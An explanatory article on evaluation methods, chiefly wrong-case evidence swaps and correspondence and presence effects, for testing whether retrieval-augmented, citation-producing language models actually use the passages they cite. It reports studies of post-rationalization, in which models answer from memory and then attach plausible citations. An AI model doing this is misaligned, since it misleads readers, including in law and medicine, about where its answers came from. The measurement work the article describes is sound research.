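# Control conditions for testing whether evidence-citing models use their evidence

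## Why do correct answers and valid citations not show that a model used its evidence?

An evidence-citing model is a language model that answers a question from supplied material and marks which items in that material support its statements. Examples include assistants that search the web and footnote their answers, and tools that answer questions about a contract or a patient's record. Readers tend to treat a footnote both as a place to check the statement and as a record of where the statement came from. Checking a statement against its source is fairly easy, but establishing where the statement came from is hard, because a model can often produce the right answer without the material and then find something in the material to cite.

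Evaluators therefore use control conditions, in which they rerun the task with one thing changed so that they can attribute a difference in the results to that change. For an evidence-citing model, they change the evidence, for instance by giving the model the evidence from a different case.

### How models receive passages and cite them

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages for each question and adds them to the model's prompt. Willison (2025) writes in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that this usually works well, but that the model may answer from its training data instead or make details up.

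In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) set a pattern that many later studies follow. They split Wikipedia and a large web crawl into 100-word passages, and a search program ranked the passages against each question. In the basic version, the prompt contained the top five passages, each with a number and a title, along with two worked examples and an instruction to answer and cite. The model wrote its answer with passage numbers in brackets after the sentences. It generated those numbers one token at a time, like the rest of the answer, so the format does nothing to ensure that the cited passage is the one that shaped the sentence.

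Commercial systems can be stricter about whether citations point to real text. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes software that splits each document into sentences, reads the model's citations in a standard format, and converts each one into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic has told developers that the results are sure to contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer shows that the cited sentence exists, but not what role the sentence played in the answer.

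Evaluators usually score the answer and the citations separately. On one of their question sets, Gao and colleagues measured correctness by how many of the reference answers appeared word for word in the model's text. For citations they used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails another. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the NLI model judges that text P entails statement s, and φ(P, s) = 0 otherwise. They computed two scores:

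- **Citation recall.** A statement s scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together.
- **Citation precision.** A citation c scores 1 if its statement passed on recall and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the other cited passages still entail s without it.

Human assessors do a similar job where organizers can afford them. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), from a shared evaluation of report-writing systems, describes how assessors graded whether each cited document fully, partially or did not support the sentence citing it. A sentence passed only if every document it cited fully supported it. This required 25,032 judgments.

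Human and automatic scores for correctness and citation validity depend only on the question, the passages, the reference answers and the finished text, not on how the model produced the text.

### Four questions about one citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use a very small example. A user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites something. An evaluator can now ask:

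1. Is the answer correct?
2. Does the cited item exist in the supplied material? This is citation validity.
3. Does the item back the statement? This is citation support, which many papers call citation correctness.
4. Did the item influence the model in making the statement?

| What happens | Correct? | Exists? | Supports? | Influenced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes "Berlin" from Document 1 and cites Document 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
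| Model has "Berlin" from training and cites Document 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model has "Berlin" from training and cites Document 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model has "Berlin" from training and cites a Document 3 that nobody supplied | yes | no | no | no |

If Document 1 wrongly named Bonn and the model copied it, the answer would be false even though the citation passed every other check. Wallat and colleagues also illustrate a case in which the model uses a passage that does not contain the statement. This would happen here if the remark about night-life had led the model to answer Berlin.

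Even in recent frontier models, a high rate of working links is weak evidence that the cited pages support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) covers 14 models working as deep research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and write a report with links. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page's content. In two models examined more closely, accuracy on that check fell by about 42% on average as the number of search steps and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, while the rates of working and relevant links barely changed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out the opposite gap in existing benchmarks for such agents, which grade support without checking whether the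 cited URLs exist.

That same paper, like many others, uses "faithfulness" to mean support, but Wallat and colleagues reserve "citation faithfulness" for a stronger property.

### What faithfulness adds, and why it does not show

Let A be the set of documents that the system retrieved, s a statement in the answer, and a one of the cited documents. Wallat and colleagues call the citation of a for s faithful if three things hold:

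- a belongs to A;
- a supports s;
- a had a causal impact on s.

Support is thus necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues concede that the causal condition is abstract, and they offer two consequences that an experimenter could test. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. An answer that survives the edit therefore does not by itself prove that the original citation was unfaithful. Second, adding irrelevant documents to the prompt should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this second consequence by planting words from an answer in other passages.

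The main worry is post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer first and then attaches a citation that seems to fit, perhaps just by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, explain that this is hard to detect because the answer is correct and the citation is well formed and points to a real passage. Close reading sometimes shows that the passage doesn't support the statement, but in the Berlin example with Document 1, it does. In that example, a faithful model and a post-rationalizing model produce identical output from the same documents, so any scoring method that uses only the documents and the output must give both models the same score. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) accordingly treats the causal influence of cited documents as an assumption that usually goes unverified.

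Some systems post-rationalize by design, answering first and adding citations afterward. Gao and colleagues had a 2023 version of ChatGPT answer with no passages, then used a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was 38.3, against 40.4 when the model was given five passages, so the answer score barely distinguished the two methods. Citation recall differed much more, at 26.7 against 73.6, but only because the search program matched passages poorly. A better matcher would close that gap without making the citations any more faithful.

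For a question like the capital of Germany, it seems not to matter whether the model used the passage it cites, as long as the passage supports the answer, since the reader can check. It matters more in law and medicine, which Wallat and colleagues single out, because the documents are hard enough that checking support takes expertise, and readers rely on the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. It matters most when the document departs from the norm. A model that answers from memory will name Berlin whatever is in the prompt, and it may likewise report the usual notice period for a contract that has an unusual one.

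Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often models cite passages they did not use. They took a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted a claim as following the passages if the model gave the false number, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original. Across six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages. The models are small, and the rates depend on the edit. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one,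 and 16.3% when it was more than a century away.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the memory claims with NLI models and did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory tends to select a passage that agrees with that memory. That explanation fits ordinary retrieval better than it fits their test. Their edit had removed the true number from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the memory claims, and a competent checker should have detected the contradiction. The result probably reflects weak checkers as much as the limits of checking whether a citation supports a claim.

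### Memory and the closed-book test

Parametric memory is what a model knows from training, stored in its parameters, as opposed to what is in its prompt. Telling a model not to use this memory does not reliably work. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) instructed open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to extract the answer from the supplied documents, and to abstain by replying "NO-RES" if no document contained it. When the prompt held a single document that lacked the answer, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B abstained only 30.23% of the time. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, seldom abstained and frequently gave the correct answer anyway. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, though even closely related models differ. Khan and Bhuyan gave the same prompt and passages to four models built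 on one 7-billion-parameter base, and found abstention rates from 15% to 52%.

The simplest way to measure how well a model can answer from memory is the closed-book test, in which the evaluator leaves out the evidence and scores the answers as before. Kim, Park and Han (2026) ran this test in *Hi-Q* on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain. To answer one of their examples, "when the battle of the birthplace of the performer of 'III' began", a system has to find the performer, then the birthplace, then the battle. Such questions look like a good test of evidence use, since few people could answer them from memory.

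Without any passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini exactly matched the reference answer on 13.1% of 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark. Also without passages, it scored 23.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.4% on HotpotQA, two similar benchmarks. With the Hi-Q retrieval system searching the full collections, the same model scored 37.4% on MuSiQue and 57.4% on HotpotQA, so on HotpotQA it reached about half of its retrieval score from memory alone. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 scored 25.0% on MuSiQue without passages, nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's score. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 rewrite the intermediate queries, it often filled in linking names that the search had not returned.

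They conclude that a stronger model makes answer accuracy "a weaker diagnostic", which is partly why they kept GPT-4o-mini for their main experiments. They were asking whether the search had found the right passages, but the same problem arises when asking whether the model used them. The more a model can answer unaided, the less a correct answer shows about the passages. GPT-5's successors presumably have even higher closed-book scores.

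The closed-book test measures only what a model could have produced from memory, and a model that knows an answer may still take it from the passage. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims whose value one model could supply without any passages, and it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. The model did ignore the evidence more often when it knew the value (13.2% of claims) than when it didn't (2.9%).

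Leaving the passages out also makes the prompt much shorter, changes the instructions, and leaves nothing to cite. If accuracy rises when the passages are put back, the cause might be their content, or the model might behave differently whenever its prompt contains documents. A test without documents also cannot show whether citations would change if the evidence changed.

To separate these possibilities, an experiment must change only the evidence and keep the question, instructions, format and amount of material fixed. If the model gives the same answer from documents unrelated to the case, its answer did not depend on the original documents, even if it cited them.

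## What does giving a model another case's evidence compare?

Suppose a tenant gives a system their lease and asks how much notice it requires. The system answers "two months" and cites clause 14. An evaluator then runs the same request with somebody else's lease in the prompt. The question still names the original tenant and flat, the instructions still ask for citations, and the substitute lease also has numbered clauses to cite. If the system again answers "two months", and the substitute lease doesn't specify two months' notice, the system did not need the tenant's lease to produce the answer.

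This rerun is a wrong-case control. The tenant's own lease is the matched evidence, the substitute is the wrong-case evidence, and the tenancy it comes from is the donor case. In *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, a study of heart-rhythm readings, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the case, the task, the evidence format and the decision history fixed, so that the swap breaks only the link between the evidence and the case. The history matters when a model answers before it receives the evidence, because a different earlier answer would be a second change.

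The substitute is a real lease, so the model still has the same kind of material to read, but no information about this tenancy beyond what leases have in common.

### Why leaving the evidence out is a weaker comparison

Deleting the lease, as in the closed-book test, is a weaker test of whether the model depends on it than substituting another case's evidence, because deletion also shortens the prompt and often requires a different instruction.

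Prompt length alone can lower a model's accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the parts of exam problems. With about 30,000 tokens (word pieces) in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost about one point on the same exam when the filler was blank space, so the effect varies a lot between models.

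Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length is not the main problem, at least for looking up facts. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar sentences about codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but the experiment shows that two prompts of equal length can produce very different results depending on the kind of text in them. Padding the no-evidence prompt to equal length would therefore not fix the comparison.

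The instruction is harder to keep fixed. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known facts. Under the standard instruction, the model had to answer only from the supplied passages or reply "Not enough information". That makes no sense without passages, so in the no-evidence condition Fasolino told the model to answer from its own knowledge. It got 83.7% right, against 77.6% with retrieved passages. Fasolino concedes that this is "not a strictly matched condition". When the model received three true but off-topic passages under the standard instruction, it abstained in all 147 runs, on questions it could mostly answer from memory. The change in instruction probably explains most of the drop from 83.7% to zero.

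The no-evidence condition is nearly useless for testing citations. *CUE-R* (2026) reports that removing the passages lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's correctness from 0.58 to 0.22 on 200 multi-hop questions. The model's score for grounding in the passages fell from 0.823 to exactly zero, but only because there were no passages left to ground its answers in. An evaluator has to supply irrelevant material to find out whether a model will cite it.

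Other researchers use the same reasoning, much as drug trials use a placebo. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes a "sham" condition that adds structure as long as the real treatment but irrelevant to the decision. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests whether attaching section headings to passages helps a search program find them. As a placebo, it uses real headings from other documents, with the same format and a similar spread of lengths. A benefit that also appears with these borrowed headings cannot come from the information the correct headings give about the passage.

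### The correspondence effect and the presence effect

The no-evidence condition becomes more useful when an evaluator runs it next to the other two. Let M, W and N be the shares of cases that a model answers correctly with matched evidence, wrong-case evidence and no evidence. Then:

- **Correspondence effect** = M − W
- **Presence effect** = W − N
- **Total effect of supplying evidence** = M − N

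The correspondence and presence effects add up to the total effect, because W cancels:

(M − W) + (W − N) = M − N

The correspondence effect is the part of the result that depends on the evidence belonging to the case. The presence effect is the part that evidence of this kind would produce whichever case it came from. It might come from useful background that cases share, a cue to answer more carefully, or distraction. Either effect can be negative.

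In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) report the accuracies needed to compute both. They gave six small models 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law. In one condition, the prompt contained five sections of an act, including the one that settles the question. In another, they replaced that section with a different one from the same act, and in a third they supplied no law. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option under all four orderings of the options.

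| Model | No law (N) | Governing section replaced (W) | Governing section present (M) | Correspondence | Presence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 24.0 | 27.3 | +3.3 | −4.7 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7 | 49.3 | 57.3 | +8.0 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 | 58.0 | 68.0 | +10.0 | +7.3 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3 | 64.0 | 76.7 | +12.7 | +6.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 84.7 | +15.3 | −0.7 | +14.7 |
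| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7 | 79.3 | 94.0 | +14.7 | +2.7 | +17.3 |

Accuracies are percentages and effects are percentage points; some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

Supplying law improved Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B by 17.3 points each. Nearly all of Qwen3.5-4B's gain depended on having the right section, while 7.3 points of Llama-3.2-3B's gain came from law that did not settle the question. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the presence effect was larger than the correspondence effect, so an evaluator who compared only "law" with "no law" would have badly overestimated how much this model relied on the governing section.

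This is a mild version of the control, because four of the five sections stayed in place and the replacement came from the same act. Some of the presence effect may therefore come from useful legal information in neighbouring sections. On a separate set of 199 bar examination questions, Mahadi and colleagues also tried irrelevant legal text of matched length. In English, all six original models did worse with this text than with no text, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. In Bangla, four of the six did better with it. It is therefore unwise to assume the sign of a presence effect without measuring it.

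Farmanfarmaian (2026) points out in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* that the split is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the numbers mean. Treating the correspondence effect as the value of relevant content requires assuming that the genuine and substitute materials differ only in relevance.

Farmanfarmaian's own experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model was given four wrong solutions to a problem and then had to solve it. It succeeded 17.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% when the solutions were for other problems and 29.1% with no solutions. The correspondence effect was about +4.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +11.8, and the presence effect was −16.4 points. So most of the damage also occurred with unrelated solutions. This result alone doesn't separate the effect of a long prompt from the effect of seeing other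 people's answers.

A large correspondence effect does not mean the evidence helped. In Fasolino's figures, the correspondence effect is 77.6 points, but the total effect is about −6. Under an instruction not to answer without relevant passages, the model depended on them completely. It would have done slightly better with no passages and permission to use its memory.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an evaluator runs 100 cases three times. The model answers 80 correctly with matched evidence, 70 with wrong-case evidence and 60 with none. The correspondence effect is 80 − 70 = 10 points, the presence effect is 70 − 60 = 10 points, and the total effect is 20 points. Half of the evidence's apparent benefit therefore also appears with another case's evidence.

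Because the same 100 cases appear in each condition, the evaluator can compare them one by one:

| | Correct with wrong-case evidence | Not correct with wrong-case evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct with matched evidence** | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| **Not correct with matched evidence** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 66 cases in the top left and the 16 in the bottom right had the same outcome both times, so they contain no information about which condition is better. The exact McNemar test uses only the 18 cases that changed. If the swap made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer "heads" in 18 tosses is

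(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.031. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the swap made no difference. The size of the effect is much less certain, with an approximate 95% interval from 2 to 18 points.

The p-value can't be calculated from the totals of 80 and 70 alone. If 10 cases had changed in favour of matched evidence and none against it, p would be 0.002. If 30 had changed in favour and 20 against, the totals would be the same, but p would be 0.20. The presence effect is also 10 points here, but it needs its own paired table for the same reason.

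Fasolino's paper shows why the direction of the changes matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, the supposedly untampered baseline had 14 cases that were correct only in the clean run and one that was correct only in the comparison run (p ≈ 0.001). Two runs with the same passages should not differ so consistently in one direction. A programming error had corrupted a passage in the baseline. After fixing it, Fasolino ran 147 pairs of identical prompts. The wording of the answers matched exactly in only 88.4% of pairs, but correctness changed in just one. It seems worth running the matched condition twice in any study of this kind, to see how many cases change when the prompt stays the same.

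The McNemar test also assumes that the cases are independent. Asking the same question in two languages or with several donors adds rows but not independent cases, and treating the rows as independent makes the p-value too small. Mahadi and colleagues therefore count their bar examination set as 199 questions, although each appears in both Bangla and English.

A significant correspondence effect shows that matched evidence changed some of the results, but not in what share of cases the model used the evidence. In the 66 cases that were correct both times, the model may have read the answer in the matched evidence and answered from memory when given another case's evidence, which would fit what Abbas and colleagues found. The 10 points are better understood as the net number of correct answers per hundred cases that the model would lose if someone mixed up the files.

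### Correct answers that cite another case

Suppose that 45 of the 70 correct answers in the wrong-case runs cite a supplied item. An evaluator who checked only correctness and citation validity would approve 45 of the 100 runs, even though the system had no evidence about the case it was asked about.

If the donor's material does not contain the same answer, the answer cannot have come from the cited item. The model must have learned it in training, worked it out from the question, or guessed. The citation is then unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the item does not support the statement. The 45 answers are direct evidence that this system attaches citations to answers it did not get from the cited items.

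The 45 cases in which the model was correct with wrong-case evidence undermine the inference that an answer came from the evidence because the model cited it. They don't establish that the model answered without using the evidence in the matched runs. At most four of the 45 were correct only with wrong-case evidence, so in at least 41 the model was also correct with the matched evidence, and in those matched runs it may well have taken the answer from the item it cited.

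How much a citation indicates about whether the model had the right file depends on how often the model cites in the matched runs. With wrong-case evidence, it cites in 45 of 70 correct answers, or 64%. If it cited in 76 of 80 with matched evidence, or 95%, a citation would still give some information about whether the right file was there. If it cited in 51 of 80, also 64%, a citation would give none.

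A check of citation support should catch most of the 45, but it can miss cases where the donor's evidence happens to match the answer. An automatic checker given only the sentence "The notice period is two months" and a clause giving two months' notice will approve the pair, even if the clause comes from someone else's lease. The model may even have copied that clause and been right by luck. Evaluators have to rule out such coincidences when they choose donors.

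The evaluator therefore needs to record what the model wrote and what it cited together. The possible results with wrong-case evidence are as follows.

| Answer and citation | What the result suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites a supplied item | The answer did not need the case's evidence, and the citation does not record its source | The donor's material contains the same answer |
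| Correct, cites nothing | The answer came from memory or from clues in the question, and the model did not invent support for it | The model often leaves out citations anyway |
| Abstains | The model will answer only when the evidence fits the case | It reacted to an unfamiliar name, or it abstains on this case with matched evidence too |
| Adopts the donor's content | The model relied on the evidence without checking that it belonged to the case | Coincidence, especially where only a few answers are possible |
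| Wrong in some other way | The model needed the case's evidence, or the unrelated text distracted it | Ordinary error, which the no-evidence condition can help to estimate |

Accuracy alone does not show these differences. In the invented example, the 30 wrong-case answers that were not correct might all be abstentions, or they might all repeat facts from the donor cases. The correspondence effect is 10 points either way. A law firm would much prefer the system that abstains, because the other will report someone else's notice period whenever the wrong lease is attached.

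Adoption is a problem for citation checks. The model took its statement from the cited item and the item supports it, so the citation can be faithful even though the answer is wrong for the case. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, 104 of the 192 wrong answers given after reading solutions to other problems matched an answer in those solutions. Some of these matches could be due to chance, so an evaluator needs a baseline. When the same model solved the problems without seeing any solutions, between 37% and 51% of its wrong answers, depending on the competition, matched the answer in one of the wrong solutions to the same problem. Chance matches with answers to unrelated problems should be rarer, but Farmanfarmaian does not report a rate for them.

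The categories can also overlap. In Fasolino's tests with falsified passages, 57.6% of the responses that repeated a false value also included a refusal to commit to an answer. An evaluator who labels every refusal "abstains" would miss the false values that reached the reader.

### Earlier tests with wrong images and scrambled passages

The wrong-case control predates language models that cite evidence. Machine translation researchers had built systems that translate a caption using the image it describes, but it was unclear whether the images affected the translations. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) kept the sentences and shuffled the images. Elliott's measure of "image awareness" is the correspondence effect, a system's score with the right image minus its score with a wrong one, averaged over sentences.

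Elliott tested three English–German translation systems on 1,014 captions, shuffling the images at random five times and scoring each translation by its similarity to a human one. With the wrong images, one system fell from 55.0 to 53.3, another fell from 57.0 to 56.8, and the third stayed at 57.3. The first system, which depended most on the images, also had the lowest scores.

Elliott's paper counts two of the three systems as sensitive to the image, but the abstract in the conference's online record counts only one. The choice of measure may explain the discrepancy. Two systems passed on similarity scores and two on the probability they gave to the human translation, but only one passed on both. The p-value of 0.0003 also overstates the evidence for the 0.2-point drop, because Elliott combined the tests from the five shuffles with a method that normally requires independent results, and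 all five used the same scores for the correct images.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, suspected that pictures seemed useless because the captions already contained everything a translator needed. They hid parts of the sentences and fed in the images in reverse order. With full sentences, the wrong images lowered their English–French system's score of 70.9 by 0.7 points. With only the first four words visible, they lowered its score of 32.3 by 6.4 points. The same design could use the images when the text was incomplete. A small correspondence effect on easy cases is therefore poor evidence that a system cannot use what it is given. The same should hold for a language model that can already answer the questions without the evidence.

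*Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (Imankulova, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in systems that start translating before the sentence is complete. The researchers reversed the order of 1,000 test images, so every sentence got the wrong image. When the systems had the full sentence from the start, the wrong images lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by 0.01 to 0.68 points across four target languages. When the English–German system had to start after one word, the wrong images lowered its score from 19.90 to 8.19.

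Most of that drop of almost 12 points was harm from the wrong image, not loss of the right image's benefit. A text-only system scored 19.18, so the right image improved the translation by less than one point. In the terms used above, the correspondence effect was +11.7, the presence effect −11.0 and the total effect +0.7. The comparison is a little rough, because the text-only system was trained separately and is not the same model with the image removed.

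In speech translation, too, a system depended on its video input without benefiting from it. Wu, Caglayan and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-based Cascaded Multimodal Speech Translation*, gave their systems features from mismatched videos. One system lost 0.4 BLEU points with the wrong video, a statistically significant drop, but even with the right video it scored 39.7, compared with 39.8 for a system with no video.

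*Beyond Triplet* (2022) describes a translation system that still outperformed its text-only baseline when it received wrong images. The paper attributes this to the images having helped during training as a kind of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. For this reason, the experiment included a condition with no image as well as one with a wrong image.

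Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether models could solve popular reading-comprehension benchmarks using only the question or only the passage. For the passage-only test, they randomly reassigned the questions and kept each passage with its answer. For the question-only test, they randomized the passages. Where a model had to choose its answer from the passage, they wrote a passage of random words with the candidate answers scattered through it. This can look like a wrong-case control for text, but they were testing the benchmarks, and they also appear to have trained models on the corrupted data. A wrong-case control changes only what a finished system receives.

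Their results are still a useful warning that a model can answer some test questions without the passage. On one benchmark of children's stories, a model without a usable passage filled in missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time, against 52.5% with the real story. SQuAD requires the model to copy its answer from the passage, so the model has almost no way to be right when the passage is wrong. On that benchmark, the score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 79.1 to 4.0.

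## How is the other case's evidence chosen and presented?

The donor's evidence in a wrong-case control is easy to choose or present badly. If the donor is too similar to the original case, the prompt may still contain the answer. If the donor is very unusual, or its evidence comes with different instructions, the model may do worse for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

### Assigning a donor to every case

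A cyclic shift ensures that no case receives its own evidence. The evaluator lists the cases and gives each one the evidence of the case a fixed number of places further down, continuing from the top when the list runs out. A random shuffle gives one case its own evidence back on average, because each of n cases has a 1/n chance of this. One such case hardly matters in a sample of 500, but it is 5% of a sample of 20. Reversing the list also works if the number of cases is even. Imankulova and colleagues did this with 1,000 images; with an odd number, the middle sentence would have kept its own image.

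A derangement shuffles the evidence among cases so that no case keeps its own. Its advantage over drawing a donor separately for each case is that every piece of evidence appears exactly as often in the wrong-case condition as in the matched one. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) relies on this property in a study of models that complete computer-aided design programs from a header stating the design's purpose. Its control gives every program another program's header under a fixed plan, so the wrong headers have the same wording and frequency as the right ones.

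A derangement of cases is not enough if several cases come from the same patient or document. Suppose an evaluator has six questions, three about patient A, two about patient B and one about patient C:

| Question | Donor after a shift of 1 | Donor after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | B1 |
| A2 | A3 | B2 |
| A3 | B1 | C1 |
| B1 | B2 | A1 |
| B2 | C1 | A2 |
| C1 | A1 | A3 |

After a shift of one, three of the six questions still get evidence about the right patient, but after a shift of three, none do. In general, if the evaluator sorts n cases by patient and the patient with the most cases has m of them, any shift from m to n − m places gives every question evidence about a different patient. If one patient has more than half the cases, no one-to-one reassignment can do this.

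Some controls reassign evidence within a single prompt. In one *CellChain* (2026) task, a model ranks candidates by their sensitivity to a drug, and each candidate comes with a history of measurements from the same cell model. The control swaps the histories between candidates, so the prompt contains the same measurements attached to the wrong candidates. A model that relies on the histories should tend to reverse its ranking, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy.

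*MetaShare* (2026) describes a similar control for agents that improve themselves by trial and error. The agent's prompt lists earlier failures, each with a change in score, an origin and a description of what the agent had tried. The control permutes the descriptions over a larger pool, which makes it "unlikely" that an entry gets its own description back. Forbidding this outright would be safer and would take very little extra code.

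### A shuffle that left a third of the link in place

A shuffle can move every record it is supposed to move and still preserve what made the records useful. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, 2026) had six copies of a language model answer questions together. Each copy, or agent, received one passage. The same two agents always received passages with relevant evidence, and the other four received irrelevant ones. Between attempts, each agent chose whose answer to read and kept a record of how useful each agent had been.

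After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues gave the agents 40 new ones. Some groups started with no records and some with the records they had built up. In a third condition, the researchers reassigned each agent's five records about other agents to different agents and left its record about itself in place. This should have broken the link between a record and the agent it described.

But an agent was useful mainly because it held evidence, and two agents did, so a record moved from one to the other still pointed to a good source. Across 12 repetitions, 47 of the 144 records about evidence holders (32.6%) still belonged to an evidence holder after the shuffle.

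This result was to be expected. The evidence holders' 24 records about themselves never moved. Over the 12 repetitions, the four other agents had 96 records about evidence holders, and each could move to any of four agents, one of whom was the other evidence holder. About 96 × 1/4 = 24 of these should have landed on an evidence holder again. The expected total is 48 out of 144, or one third, which almost exactly matches what happened.

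Chu and colleagues describe their control, which shuffles the records, as a partial disruption. They measured "regret", the reward an agent loses by not consulting its best source, and expressed differences as a percentage of the regret agents had with no records. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, regret was 7.4% lower with correctly assigned records than with shuffled ones. With Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, it was 4.7% lower, with a 95% interval from 11.2% lower to 1.8% higher. The Gemma result is hard to interpret because a complete shuffle might have produced a clearer difference.

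The same thing can happen with documents. If a landlord uses the same template for every flat, a tenant can receive a neighbour's lease and still have the right notice period. It therefore helps to identify the property of the evidence that determines the answer and check that each donor differs from the recipient in that property. For the agents, a shuffle that sent every evidence holder's record to an agent without evidence would have ensured this difference.

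### How similar the donor should be

A model can easily ignore a donor on an unrelated topic, but a donor on the same topic can mislead it. Oh and Thorne (2023) measured the difference on 2,539 questions in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*. They gave a reading model the passage with the answer, then added one to four others and counted how often an answer that was correct with the first passage alone became wrong.

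| Passages added | Random passages | Passages that share many words with the question but lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 15.9% |

The correct passage was present throughout, so these figures measure distraction, not the loss of evidence. The reader was an older model trained on this set of questions, and a current model might resist distraction better. Still, a gap this large suggests that "wrong-case evidence" can mean quite different things depending on how the evaluator finds it. Liu's experiment with secret codes supports this for small language models, since similar sentences did far more damage than random text.

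Recent models also differ in how they respond to on-topic passages that lack the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took difficult questions that a model had got wrong from memory and supplied either passages containing the answer or on-topic passages without it. In most runs, the prompt also included the model's earlier wrong answer. When the passages contained the answer, all four models abstained less than 3% of the time. When they didn't, Gemma-4-31B abstained in 57.8% of responses, Qwen3.5-35B in 41.8%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 31.9%, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano in only 0.6%.

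A similar donor can make the correspondence effect larger or smaller. It may contain a competing answer, such as a different notice period. If the model gives that answer, accuracy with wrong-case evidence falls and the effect grows. A similar donor may also provide useful background, as neighbouring sections of the same act probably did in Mahadi and colleagues' legal questions, which raises that accuracy and shrinks the effect.

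It therefore seems best to use both random and same-topic donors and report the results separately. Random donors are a reasonable default for testing whether the model needs the case's evidence at all. Same-topic donors are closer to the mistakes a real search program makes, and they test whether the model can distinguish the case from a similar one.

### Checking that the answer is gone

A donor document that contains the correct answer spoils the comparison for that case. Pagadala and colleagues chose on-topic documents that human annotators had not marked as evidence, and rejected any that contained the correct answer. They also rejected any that contained the model's earlier wrong answer, because such a document might have given the model a new reason to repeat its mistake.

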